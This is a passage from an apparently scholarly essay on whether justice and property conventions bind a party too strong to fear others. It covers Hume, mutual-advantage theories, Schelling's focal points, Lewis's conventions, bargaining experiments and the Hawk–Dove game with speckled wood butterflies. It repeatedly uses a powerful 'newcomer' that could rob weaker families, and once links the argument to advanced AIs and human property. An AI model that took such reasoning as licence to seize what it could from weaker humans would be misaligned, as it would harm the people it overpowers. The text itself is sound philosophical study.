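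Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, finds in both of Hume's books the view that sympathy also extends people's moral concern to everyone the rules cover. A trader who deals fairly with foreigners for profit may therefore come to think it wrong to cheat them.

This could happen in the valley if the newcomer had a reason to trade. But in the paragraph just before it, 3.20, Hume describes the opposite case, in which nature has given each person everything needed to survive and reproduce alone. He says such people would have no use for restraint, and each would put himself before every other being whenever he could. The newcomer is like this solitary person because it needs nobody, and like the human masters in 3.18 because it has nothing to fear. Hume thinks justice spreads because both sides gain from their dealings, and the newcomer may have nothing to gain.

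### Does justice exclude the vulnerable?

Philosophers call theories like Hume's "justice as mutual advantage" because they treat justice as rules that people follow for their mutual benefit. The usual criticism is the Vulnerability Objection. Suppose three people produce more by working together, and a fourth is too disabled to add anything. The three gain nothing by sharing with her, so on such a theory she has no claim in justice to a share. Yet as Eriksson observes, many people think that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because of illness or disability.

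Martha Nussbaum directs this criticism at John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the idea of a social contract. In a text published on the website of the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), she objects that Rawls still assumed the parties to the contract were roughly equal in power and resources, an assumption she traces to Hume. According to Zagorac, she argues that Hume's criteria exclude people with disabilities, women and animals. Her own theory assumes that love and compassion tie people together as well as advantage, so justice can apply between very unequal parties. It would give the newcomer duties to the families, but would restrain the newcomer only if it felt some of that compassion.

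Barry separates what people would agree to for their own benefit from what can survive impartial appraisal. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Barry notes that one could extend this to all creatures that can suffer, by imagining negotiators on Noah's Ark who don't know their own species, but he doubts that it helps to wonder what one would want as a flea. Once people accept that bears suffer when men set dogs on them for sport, they have enough reason to condemn the practice. Robbing the families would be wrong for an equally simple reason, and the newcomer's strength would be no excuse. Barry assumes that a person can have a duty without gaining from it, so his argument covers a party that no one can punish, but it gives that party no selfish motive to comply.

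David Gauthier accepts the exclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In a passage that Sugden quotes, he writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He assumes that morality has to be something a rational person would accept for his own advantage. To readers who find this counterintuitive, he replies that he prefers "trusting theory rather than intuition" (quoted in Van Schoelandt, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, 2022). His view is consistent, but it implies that the newcomer would owe the families nothing, because they could offer it nothing that it couldn't get without their agreement.

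Baier denies that the exclusion has to follow. Adults can make property rules that give children rights, even though children don't make the rules. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak *can't depend on* the conventions of the strong to protect them, not that those conventions could never do so. Her reply assumes that the strong have some reason of their own to include the weak. Adults have reasons to protect children, whom they love and who will grow up. The newcomer might include the families in its rules, but Baier's argument gives it no reason to.

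### Vanderschraaf's game

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that mutual advantage doesn't require each person to contribute in order to benefit. He supports this with a repeated game, which he developed further in his book *Strategic Justice*. As Eriksson explains it, each round pairs people at random and gives them roles. A provider has a good, such as a sack of grain, and decides how much of it to offer a recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole sack. An inactive recipient, such as someone who is ill, can do neither and gets whatever the provider gives her.

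A provider who meets an inactive recipient could safely keep everything. To prevent this, the players track who is innocent and who is guilty. A provider must offer half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one, and anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. An active recipient accepts offers from innocent providers and destroys the goods of guilty ones. Someone who cheats a sick neighbour therefore loses most of his later harvests and gets no help when he falls ill himself. If people are inactive often enough, they all do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with active partners.

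Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky provider who only meets inactive recipients. Even he gains from the rule if he is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. A simplified calculation gives the same number. Suppose a fraction *x* of a sack is worth √*x* to him, so that the first half is worth more than the second, and that he is a provider whenever he isn't inactive. Let *q* be the proportion of rounds in which he is inactive.

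- If everyone shares equally, he gets half a sack every time, worth √0.5, or about 0.7071.
- If nobody shares with inactive people, he gets a whole sack, worth 1, when he is a provider and nothing when he is inactive. His average is 1 − *q*.

Sharing is better for him when 0.7071 is greater than 1 − *q*, or *q* is greater than 0.2929. The newcomer is never ill or helpless, so its *q* is zero. Sharing would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.7071 in every round and bring it nothing in return. The families couldn't punish it for refusing, because it would never need their help and they are assumed to be powerless, so they couldn't destroy its goods.

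Eriksson argues that the game doesn't protect even all vulnerable humans. Healthy people would do better still under a rule that covered temporary illness but excluded anyone who was permanently and recognisably unable to contribute, since the same food would then feed fewer people. The threat of punishment doesn't answer her objection, because the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour among selfish people. Vanderschraaf needs to explain why they would choose to punish someone for refusing to help those who can never contribute.

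How damaging this is depends on which objection he is answering. Van Schoelandt distinguishes three charges against a system of mutual advantage: that it can't protect the vulnerable, that it isn't guaranteed to, and that it probably won't. The first is the strongest, and one working example is enough to refute it. Van Schoelandt concedes that no guarantee is available and leaves the question of probability to further research. Vanderschraaf even worries that his theory might extend justice too far, to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. But his theory permits so many different rules that the families can't tell from it which one to expect.

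Sugden reaches a similar result from a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, the others collected money for him, and in Sugden's model anyone who had refused to contribute lost his own claim to help. Sugden then adds a few people who can fall ill but can never contribute, and a rule that they always qualify for help. If there aren't too many of them, each of the others still does better by paying than by losing his claim. Sugden doesn't call this mutual advantage, because the contributors get nothing from the people they support. He thinks the rule would begin among people who could help one another, and that they would then extend it out of humanity or because "everyone should contribute" easily becomes "everyone should contribute if they can".

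Self-interest could protect the families if there were several newcomers who needed one another. The newcomers might have property rules among themselves, extend those rules to the families, and refuse to deal with any newcomer that robbed a barn. Each would then have a selfish reason to leave the barns alone, however weak the families were. But this protection would last only as long as the newcomers kept applying the rules to the families. If they agreed to stop, they could divide up the valley without breaking any rule they enforced on one another.

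## Focal points and conventions in Schelling and Lewis, 1960–1969

Hume thought people settle on the same rules of ownership because the same connections between people and things occur to all of them. His evidence was stories such as the quarrel over the wine. The economist Thomas Schelling asked real people to make matching choices without talking to one another.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, introduces the problem with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed where to meet. If he goes where he would like to wait, she may not think of it. Guessing where she would like to wait is no better, because she is trying to guess where he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other will think of it too. Schelling calls such a solution a focal point.

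His respondents faced puzzles of the same kind, in which they succeeded only if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads, 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner, 24 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1, about two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which everyone receives if all name the same | $1,000,000, 12 of 41 |
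| Divide $100 into two piles | Equal piles, 36 of 41 |
| Pick a meeting place on a map after parachuting into the area | The bridge, 7 of 8 |

Two of Schelling's respondents would match about one time in three on the upper left corner alone, compared with one time in sixteen for two people ticking squares at random. Schelling called his sample unscientific, but Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* that later experimenters have repeatedly confirmed that people are good at such puzzles.

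A focal point has to be conspicuous, and it helps if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and all of them met, while four others each chose a different crossroads. Different people also find different things conspicuous. When Schelling told people to meet a stranger somewhere in New York City, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. He suspected they chose it because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York end there.

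### When interests conflict

The parachutists' interests conflict a little if they dislike walking. Each would like to meet near where he landed but would rather walk a long way than never meet. Schelling calls this tacit bargaining, in which people with partly opposed interests must reach an agreement with little or no communication.

In one of Schelling's bargaining games, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both say heads. The prizes are reversed if both say tails, and neither gets anything if they differ. Sixteen of the 22 people playing A chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 playing B, who accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to say heads.

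Another game is closer to property. One player receives a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. The first may erase the X, and the second may write one. If exactly one sheet has an X at the end, its holder gets $3 and the other player gets $2. Otherwise they get nothing. Of the 22 people who started with the X, 18 kept it, and 14 of the 19 with blank sheets left them blank. Leaving the sheet blank was sensible, because against opponents who keep the X 18 times in 22, it earns $1.64 on average, while writing an X earns $0.55. Schelling explains that most players left their sheets alone because the status quo is more obvious than any change to it.

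Rivers can settle disputes over land in the same way. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies. Each commander wants as much territory as he can get without fighting, and must send his troops to a line before he knows where the other army will stop. If the lines overlap or leave a gap, the armies fight. On each side, 14 people drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, so of the 56 possible pairings across the two sides, only one would have avoided a battle. A road would have made just as good a border, but the map had several roads and only one river.

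Schelling thought focal points also matter when people can talk. In most negotiations each side would concede more rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so neither has an obvious reason to stop conceding at any particular point. A precedent can supply one, and he observed that negotiators often follow an earlier strike settlement almost by default, even when the circumstances differ. Someone who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to 50 can stand firm there by asking, "If not here, where?", but if he retreats to 49 he looks as if he will keep retreating.

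Focal points don't make the result fair. In one version of the parachute problem, only one player knew where the other had landed, and nearly everyone with this knowledge resigned himself to walking the whole way. Schelling adds that a parachutist might do even better by announcing his position and saying that his radio could send messages but not receive them. A powerful newcomer in the valley might likewise declare a new boundary and refuse to hear objections, so focal points can help the strong redraw property as well as help the weak keep it.

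### Possession as a focal point

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, applies the idea to ownership with a simple game. Ann and Ben both want a field worth 9 to either of them. Each can claim it or defer to the other. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1.

| | Ben claims | Ben defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims** | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| **Ann defers** | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

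In one equilibrium Ann claims and Ben defers, which Myerson interprets as Ann's owning the field. In another, Ben owns it. There is also an equilibrium without ownership, in which each claims at random. If Ben claims with probability *q*, claiming earns Ann 9(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 9 − 10*q*, and deferring earns her 0. Each is therefore indifferent when the other claims with probability 0.9. If both claim with that probability, they fight 81 per cent of the time, and the losses from fighting cancel the gains from claiming alone, leaving each with an average of 0. Ben also gets 0 when Ann owns the field, so although he would rather own it himself, her ownership leaves him no worse off than the equilibrium without ownership.

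Many rules could pick out an owner. The field might go to the hungrier family, but then Ann and Ben would have to compare their hunger, and each would exaggerate. It might go to the taller person, which is easy to check, but height is unlikely to occur to both of them in a quarrel about land. "Whoever has it keeps it" is easy to check and more likely to occur to both. People can usually see who has a thing without knowing anything about that person's needs, past or character, and usually only one person has it. The rule also requires no change, as in the game with the X.

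The rule works less well when possession is unclear. Hume's two Greek colonies could not use it to divide an empty city, and a fallow field may look as if nobody has it. Farmers can mark their fields with visible signs, such as hedges. Once people coordinate on public signs, they can also transfer property without moving anything. Myerson points out that a handshake before witnesses can be enough to make a buyer the owner, because everyone then expects the buyer, not the seller, to claim the thing.

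### Why a small theft may matter

If everyone's restraint depends on one obvious line, a small step across it can do more damage than its size suggests. Schelling's example is the largely tacit agreement not to use poison gas in the Second World War. The armies could have tried to permit a little gas, or gas only against soldiers or only in defence, but enemies could hardly settle how much, where and when without talking. The rule "no gas" was easier to agree on because it left no such questions to settle. Schelling suggests that people may respect such a rule because, once someone breaks it, they can't be sure of finding another in time to stop the conflict from spreading.

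Property may be similar. Suppose Ben has ten sacks of grain, Ann takes one, and getting it back would mean a fight as bad for him as losing three sacks. If he is sure she will stop at one, he should let her keep it. But if he thinks giving way creates an even chance of losing the other nine, he should fight, because giving way would lose him 5.5 sacks on average. Ann knows this, so she has a reason not to take even one sack. Some writers on AI have since used this kind of argument to suggest that advanced AIs would leave human property alone.

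The argument is weaker if there is another obvious place to stop. A tenth of every harvest is a conspicuous share, and people have paid tithes for centuries without losing the rest. Schelling was struck by how often negotiators settle on round shares, such as the 1 per cent of national product that the countries that funded the United Nations' relief agency after the war agreed to contribute. A newcomer might take a tenth of the grain every year and leave the families confident of keeping the rest. The argument also depends on the thief having something to fear from a wider conflict.

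### Lewis's definition

Schelling explained how people might solve a coordination problem once, and the philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how they go on solving it. In *Convention* (1969) he argued that precedent is a source of focal points. If Ann and Ben met at the bridge last time, the bridge stands out this time, even if they first chose it by chance. Each success makes the next more likely, until everyone expects everyone else to go there.

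Lewis restated his definition in 1975. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a regularity in what people do or believe is a convention in a population if these six conditions nearly always hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. This belief gives each person a reason to conform.
4. People generally prefer that everyone conform, rather than slightly fewer than everyone.
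5. Some other regularity could also have satisfied conditions 3 and 4.
6. Everyone knows all of this, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The families' respect for one another's fields meets most of the conditions. Each family leaves the others' fields alone and expects the same of its neighbours. Ann believes Ben will claim his field, so she has a reason to defer, since otherwise she would have to fight him. The families could also have used another rule, such as drawing lots for the fields every spring.

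Sugden and Vanderschraaf dropped condition 4 so that property could count as a convention. Ben defers to Ann because she will claim the field, but he doesn't want her to claim it. If she forgot, he would lose nothing and might get the field. The 1969 version was even stricter, since it also required people to have roughly the same preferences about what everyone does.

Condition 6 requires what philosophers call common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Schelling had already argued that people need something like it to draw certain conclusions about one another, and Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis. Without common knowledge, people who agree about a boundary may still fight over it. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that a hedge is the boundary between their farms, but Ann thinks Ben believes it is the stream on her side of the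 hedge. She will expect him to cross the hedge and plough her land, and may attack him when he only comes to trim the hedge.

Taken literally, though, common knowledge involves an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and few new conventions could become established in a large society if everyone had to hold all those beliefs. Farmers can probably manage with less. If Ben has ploughed up to the hedge and no further for ten years, Ann has good enough evidence of what he will do next spring.

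Whether the newcomer falls under the convention depends partly on who is counted in the population. Among the families alone, the conditions nearly always hold. With the newcomer included, they may still hold if it robs one barn a year, because Lewis allows exceptions, but not if it robs every barn every night. The definition doesn't give the newcomer a reason to stop in either case. Under condition 3, people in a convention *have* such a reason, so an outsider who lacks one is not a party to it.

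Precedent may not help either, because the same history can support several rules. The families remember that whoever farmed a field one year farmed it again the next. A newcomer looking at the same record might notice that nobody ever resisted anyone much stronger, and expect the families to give way.

### Experiments with unequal prizes

Schelling believed that a rational player would accept the smaller share if the focal point gave it to him. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that people often don't. They paired students anonymously with others in the same class and asked each to choose X or Y. In the version with equal prizes, both players received $5 if they chose the same letter. X was the natural choice, and 76 per cent picked it, so two players chosen at random would match 64 per cent of the time.

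The experimenters then made the prizes unequal. If both players chose X, one got $5 and the other got slightly more, and if both chose Y, the amounts were swapped. With a larger prize of $5.10, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent. It was 46 per cent with $6 and 47 per cent with $10. The students would have matched 50 per cent of the time by tossing coins. At $6 and $10, most players chose the letter that favoured themselves. At $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did, perhaps out of politeness or because they expected the other side to insist. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased matching when the two players' prizes were equal but not when they were unequal.

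These results count against an account of property based on focal points, because ownership nearly always gives one person more than the other. But X and Y have no connection with either player, whereas a barn has an obvious connection with the family that fills it. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) tested cues that connect an object with a player. Two players saw a nine-by-nine grid that held discs worth money, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Each player secretly claimed the discs he wanted, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each player had one disc nearer to his base, while in others both discs were in the middle column, equally far from the two bases. The table gives the share of the available money that the players could expect to earn together.

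| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer each player | Both discs in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

With discs worth £6 and £5, about three-quarters of the players claimed the nearer one, including many whose nearer disc was the £5 one. Nearness still helped when the discs were worth £8 and £3. At £10 and £1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. So a focal point can still help when the payoffs are somewhat unequal, but it helps less as players stand to gain more by ignoring it.

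Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, suggest that nearness may have worked because it made players think of ownership. This possibility makes the experiment more relevant to property but also harder to interpret, because the players had grown up with the idea that things belong to people and may have applied a convention they already knew. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people without a convention of property, or a newcomer that had never learned of it, would behave.

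Being first may have a similar effect. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues describe, two players could earn 600 and 200 points if they coordinated, but disagreed about who should get the 600. They reached one particular player's preferred outcome in 19 per cent of cases when they chose at the same time, and in 62 per cent when that player chose first, even though the other player couldn't see the choice. Going first gave no physical advantage, but apparently both players took it as a sign of who should get more.

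People object more to giving way than to getting less. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, separated the two with a game in which the same player does better wherever the pair coordinates. For example, a couple choose between two pizza restaurants, and only the wife is fond of pizza. The husband gets the worse evening either way, so he has no reason to hold out for either restaurant. Pairs coordinated more often in this game than when each player preferred a different outcome, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. Property is more like the games with conflicting preferences, where coordination is harder, because the person who leaves a field to its owner could have had it.

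The result changes again when players can negotiate. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players make and revise their claims on screen for 90 seconds in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*. The players rarely left money unclaimed and tried to divide it as equally as they could. Nearness mattered mainly for deciding who got the larger share when an exactly equal division was impossible. Schelling had expected such cues to matter more in open negotiation. If the families and the newcomer could negotiate, "we already have it" might be a weaker argument than it looks, especially if the families had a great deal and the newcomer had nothing.

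### What a newcomer would need

Possession can work as a focal point only if the newcomer notices it and sees that it matters. Even people from different countries follow different cues. In a 2014 experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow a cue towards an unequal division, while Americans responded more to a cue towards an equal one. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) proposes that the prominence of a word is related to how often it appears in large collections of text. If so, a newcomer might learn what stands out to the families by reading their books. Myerson is less hopeful about dealings between societies, because he thinks societies strengthen their own rules by treating them as universal, which makes it harder for them to recognise anyone else's.

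The newcomer must also expect the families to act on the rule. In Myerson's game, Ann defers only because she thinks Ben will claim the field. If the newcomer knows the families would rather hand over a field than fight for it, their past possession gives it no reason to defer, even if it recognizes the field as theirs.

Finally, the newcomer must have something to lose if both sides claim the same thing. Suppose it could take the field from Ben unharmed even if he resisted. Its payoff when both claim would then be 9 instead of −1, so claiming would earn it 9 whatever Ben did. The only equilibrium left would be the one in which the newcomer claims and Ben defers, so they would not need a focal point to choose between equilibria.

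In an experiment published in 2025, Isoni and colleagues put 100 people in a milder version of this position. The grids were the same as in 2013, but when both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc. A player could claim everything without risking his own earnings, though he might destroy what the other player would have earned. Depending on the game, between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything. Most of the other claims were for one of the most equal shares available, though some players may not have realised that claiming everything was safe. Isoni and colleagues take these choices as evidence that many players asked what would be best for the pair. A newcomer that thought this way might leave the barns alone even if it had nothing to fear from the families, but it would have to count them as partners.

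## The Hawk–Dove game and its tests on animals, 1973–2023

Hume's farmers know that they share an interest, and the people in Lewis's theory have beliefs about one another's beliefs. Butterflies presumably have neither, yet an intruding butterfly will often leave a patch of sunlight to the male already there. If animals can follow a rule of ownership, such a rule can begin without anyone understanding it. In the 1970s, biologists began to explain this kind of behaviour with a version of game theory. Maynard Smith (1989) recalled in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that natural selection takes the place of reason in this version. Payoffs measure offspring. Animals inherit their strategies instead of choosing them, and strategies that produce more offspring become more common.

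### Why animals hold back in fights

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to kill, even though the winner may gain mates or a territory and natural selection might therefore be expected to favour the deadliest methods. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

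The accepted explanation for restrained fighting was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought this was rarely enough. If an animal that fights to kill wins more mates than its restrained rivals, its descendants will spread even if the species suffers. Restraint therefore had to benefit the individual animal.

They tested this idea with a computer simulation of five strategies. At each move an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. A "Hawk" always fought dangerously. A "Mouse" never did, and fled from any opponent that did. A "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless its opponent fought dangerously, and then did the same. In a population of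 Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse 19.5, because the Mouse ran away unhurt and saved time. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averaged −18.1 and a Retaliator 29. So all-out fighting could be bad for the fighter as well as for the species.

The result depended on what an animal could expect after retreating. Maynard Smith and Price gave an unhurt loser a payoff of 0, because it could look for another mate. When they considered a species in which retreating was as bad as a serious injury, as it might be if each animal had only one chance to breed, Hawk became the best strategy. Leimar and McNamara give honeybee queens as a real example in *Game theory in biology* (2023), a review of fifty years of such work. Newly emerged queens fight to the death, since at most one of them can inherit the colony.

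Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of a population follows it, no rare alternative can outperform it. Write E(S, T) for the average payoff to an animal that uses strategy S against an opponent that uses T. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative T one of these two conditions holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S).
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S), and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

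While T is rare, nearly every opponent uses S, so under condition 1 T does worse from the start. Condition 2 covers ties. If T does as well as S against S, it may become more common by chance, but its users then begin to meet one another, and S does better against T than T does against itself. Every ESS is an equilibrium, since no animal would gain by switching, but an equilibrium that fails condition 2 is not an ESS.

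The simulation contains such a tie. Mice and Retaliators treat each other gently, so every pairing of the two averages 29, and Mice can slowly accumulate among Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price still called Retaliator an ESS, but calculated that once Mice exceeded 7 per cent of the population, Retaliators would lose ground to a strategy that occasionally tries a dangerous attack and persists if the opponent doesn't hit back.

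### The Hawk–Dove game

Maynard Smith and Parker set out a simple form of the Hawk–Dove game in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). The 1973 paper often gets credit for the game, but Leimar and McNamara point out that it doesn't contain it. Two equally strong animals want a resource worth *V*, such as a territory. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them suffers an injury, which is a loss of *C*. A Dove displays, and leaves if its opponent attacks.

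A Hawk therefore takes the whole resource from a Dove. Two Doves settle the matter harmlessly, and each has an even chance of winning. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C*. The table gives the payoff to the animal named on the left, with figures for *V* = 4 and *C* = 10.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −3 | *V* = 4 |
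| **Dove** | 0 | *V*/2 = 2 |

With these figures, neither strategy can take over completely. A rare Hawk among Doves gets 4 while the Doves get 2, so Hawks spread. A rare Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks average −3, so Doves spread. The population settles where the two do equally well. If a share *p* of opponents play Hawk, then:

- a Hawk averages *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*;
- a Dove averages (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

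Setting these equal and simplifying gives *V* − *pC* = 0, or *p* = *V*/*C*. In the example, 40 per cent play Hawk. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If Hawks made up half the population, they would average 0.5 and Doves 1, so the Hawks' share would fall. If Hawks made up 30 per cent, they would average 1.9 and Doves 1.4, so the Hawks' share would rise.

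The same result can come about in two ways. Four animals in ten may always play Hawk, or every animal may play Hawk in four contests out of ten. In the second case the mixture is an ESS by condition 2. Every strategy earns 1.2 against the mixture, but the mixture earns more against a mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability *q* than the mutant earns against its own kind. The difference is *C*(*V*/*C* − *q*)²/2, which is 1.8 for a mutant that always plays Hawk.

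If no animal fought, each would average 2. In the mixture, 16 per cent of contests are between two Hawks, and each of these reduces the pair's combined payoff by 10, which accounts for the missing 0.8 per animal. If *V* were greater than *C*, the outcome would be worse still, because fighting would be the better choice even against a Hawk, and the whole population would play Hawk.

### Ownership as a way to settle contests

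Two animals could avoid these losses if both could tell which of them should give way. Often one animal is already in a place when the other arrives. Maynard Smith and Parker asked whether this difference could settle a contest even if it had no effect on either animal's strength or on what either stood to gain. Biologists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry.

The bourgeois strategy is to fight as an owner and give way as an intruder. Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests and always knows its role. When two bourgeois animals meet, the owner keeps the resource, worth 4, without a fight, so each animal averages 2 per contest.

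A Hawk in a bourgeois population also gets 4 whenever it is the owner. As an intruder it meets an owner that fights back, and averages −3, so its overall average is 0.5. A Dove gets 2 as an owner, because the intruder only displays, and 0 as an intruder, so it averages 1. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, give the payoffs for every pairing, including those with the anti-bourgeois strategy, which gives way as an owner and fights as an intruder. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10 they are:

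| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a bourgeois | Against an anti-bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Anti-bourgeois** | −1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 |

Against a bourgeois opponent, a bourgeois animal averages *V*/2, a Hawk (3*V* − *C*)/4, a Dove *V*/4 and an anti-bourgeois animal (2*V* − *C*)/4. The bourgeois always does better than the Dove and the anti-bourgeois. It does better than the Hawk when 2*V* > 3*V* − *C*, which simplifies to *V* < *C*. The bourgeois strategy is therefore an ESS whenever *V* is less than *C*.

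The bourgeois strategy can also replace the mixture of Hawks and Doves. A lone bourgeois animal in the mixture earns 1.2 like everyone else, because Hawk and Dove both earn 1.2 there. But if bourgeois animals become a little more common by chance, they earn 2 on average when they meet one another, while members of the mixture earn only 0.8 on average against them. Once animals can recognise ownership, the mixture therefore fails condition 2 and is no longer an ESS.

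The same calculations hold for the anti-bourgeois strategy with "owner" and "intruder" swapped, so it is also an ESS whenever *V* is less than *C*. Two anti-bourgeois animals never fight either, and each averages 2. In a population with only bourgeois and anti-bourgeois animals, the more common strategy would earn more and take over, much as drivers do better on the side of the road that most others use. So the game explains why animals might let ownership settle a contest, but not why the owner should win, and theorists have since looked for reasons outside the game.

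Maynard Smith and Parker admitted that they had no example of a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry, because almost any real difference between contestants probably has some effect on strength or stakes. They claimed only that animals could settle contests by convention even if the difference had no such effect. Like Myerson in his game, they assumed that an intruder has something to lose from a fight.

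### Speckled wood butterflies

The most famous test took place in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976. The zoologist Nick Davies noticed male speckled wood butterflies perching in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. Each male followed his patch as it moved with the sun, and waited there for females. When another male came down from the treetops, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the intruder left.

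Davies described his experiments in an interview with Sridhar, *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018). When he first netted residents and kept them away, a male from the treetops took over the empty patch every time, so the intruders had evidently wanted the patches. He then let a newcomer settle before releasing the original resident. To his amazement, the newcomer won every contest, even when it had been there for only a minute or two and the other male had held the patch for hours. The bourgeois strategy predicts this result, because the males had swapped roles but were presumably as strong as before.

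In about five cases, Davies managed to put a second male into an occupied patch without the resident noticing. When the two males met, they fought much harder than usual. In his excitement, Davies forgot to record which male ended up with the patch. The harder fighting also fits the bourgeois strategy, since each male may have been behaving as an owner.

Time in a net might have weakened the original residents. To check, Davies released some of them when their patches were empty, and they quickly settled there again. They still wanted the patches, but the test didn't show whether they could have won a fight. Other researchers later suggested that the residents had cooled down in the net and lost because their rivals were warmer. Davies had thought this unlikely, because the males in the treetops were in warm sunshine too.

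Later studies didn't confirm that the current resident always wins. For *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed males fighting over sunlit patches. The males' contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days, much longer than the brief flights Davies saw, though later ones were shorter. According to Leimar and McNamara, field observers also found that when a resident left for a while and another male moved in, the former resident usually won the patch back after an aerial contest.

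A former owner's victory doesn't by itself rule out a convention. Butterflies could in principle have a rule that favours the earlier owner, just as people still own their houses when they go out. But under such a rule the newcomer should have left when the owner returned. The former owner had to win a contest, which suggests that the outcome depended on something besides a shared rule.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations of speckled wood butterflies to find out why residents win. They found that the males didn't use residency as an arbitrary cue, and they also ruled out body temperature. Their results suggested that more aggressive males tend to become residents and then keep winning, partly because earlier victories make later ones more likely. They concluded that truly arbitrary settlement of contests "may be rare or non-existent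 in the wild".

Motivation also affects who wins. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which male butterflies that had recently met females near a territory fought for longer and were more likely to win. Holding a good territory helps males mate. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let females choose between two males in an enclosure with a single patch of sunlight. The resident got about twice as many matings, mainly because males found females flying through the light.

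Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to see an arbitrary convention in his results. He now thinks the contests were short because patches were plentiful. Most males got one eventually, so an intruder had little reason to fight for any particular patch. This explains why one male gave way quickly, but not why the intruder was the one to leave, since the resident could have found another patch too. Davies suspects that owners are usually better fighters.

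The butterflies may not have been competing as the model requires. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, points out that male butterflies have no weapons and may not be able to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. He suggests that each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female, and that the contest ends when one gives up. Males that have been somewhere longer might feel safer there and so persist longer. On this account, residents could usually win without any rule about ownership, and the cost *C* of an injury would play no part in the explanation.

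One odd result fits Takeuchi's idea. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) reports that male speckled woods given a small red mark won more often than those given a green one. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (2026) proposes that red made a male look less attractive, so his opponent soon lost interest and left him in possession. Davies had also marked his butterflies with coloured spots, and regretted never checking whether the colours affected who won.

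### Spiders and birds

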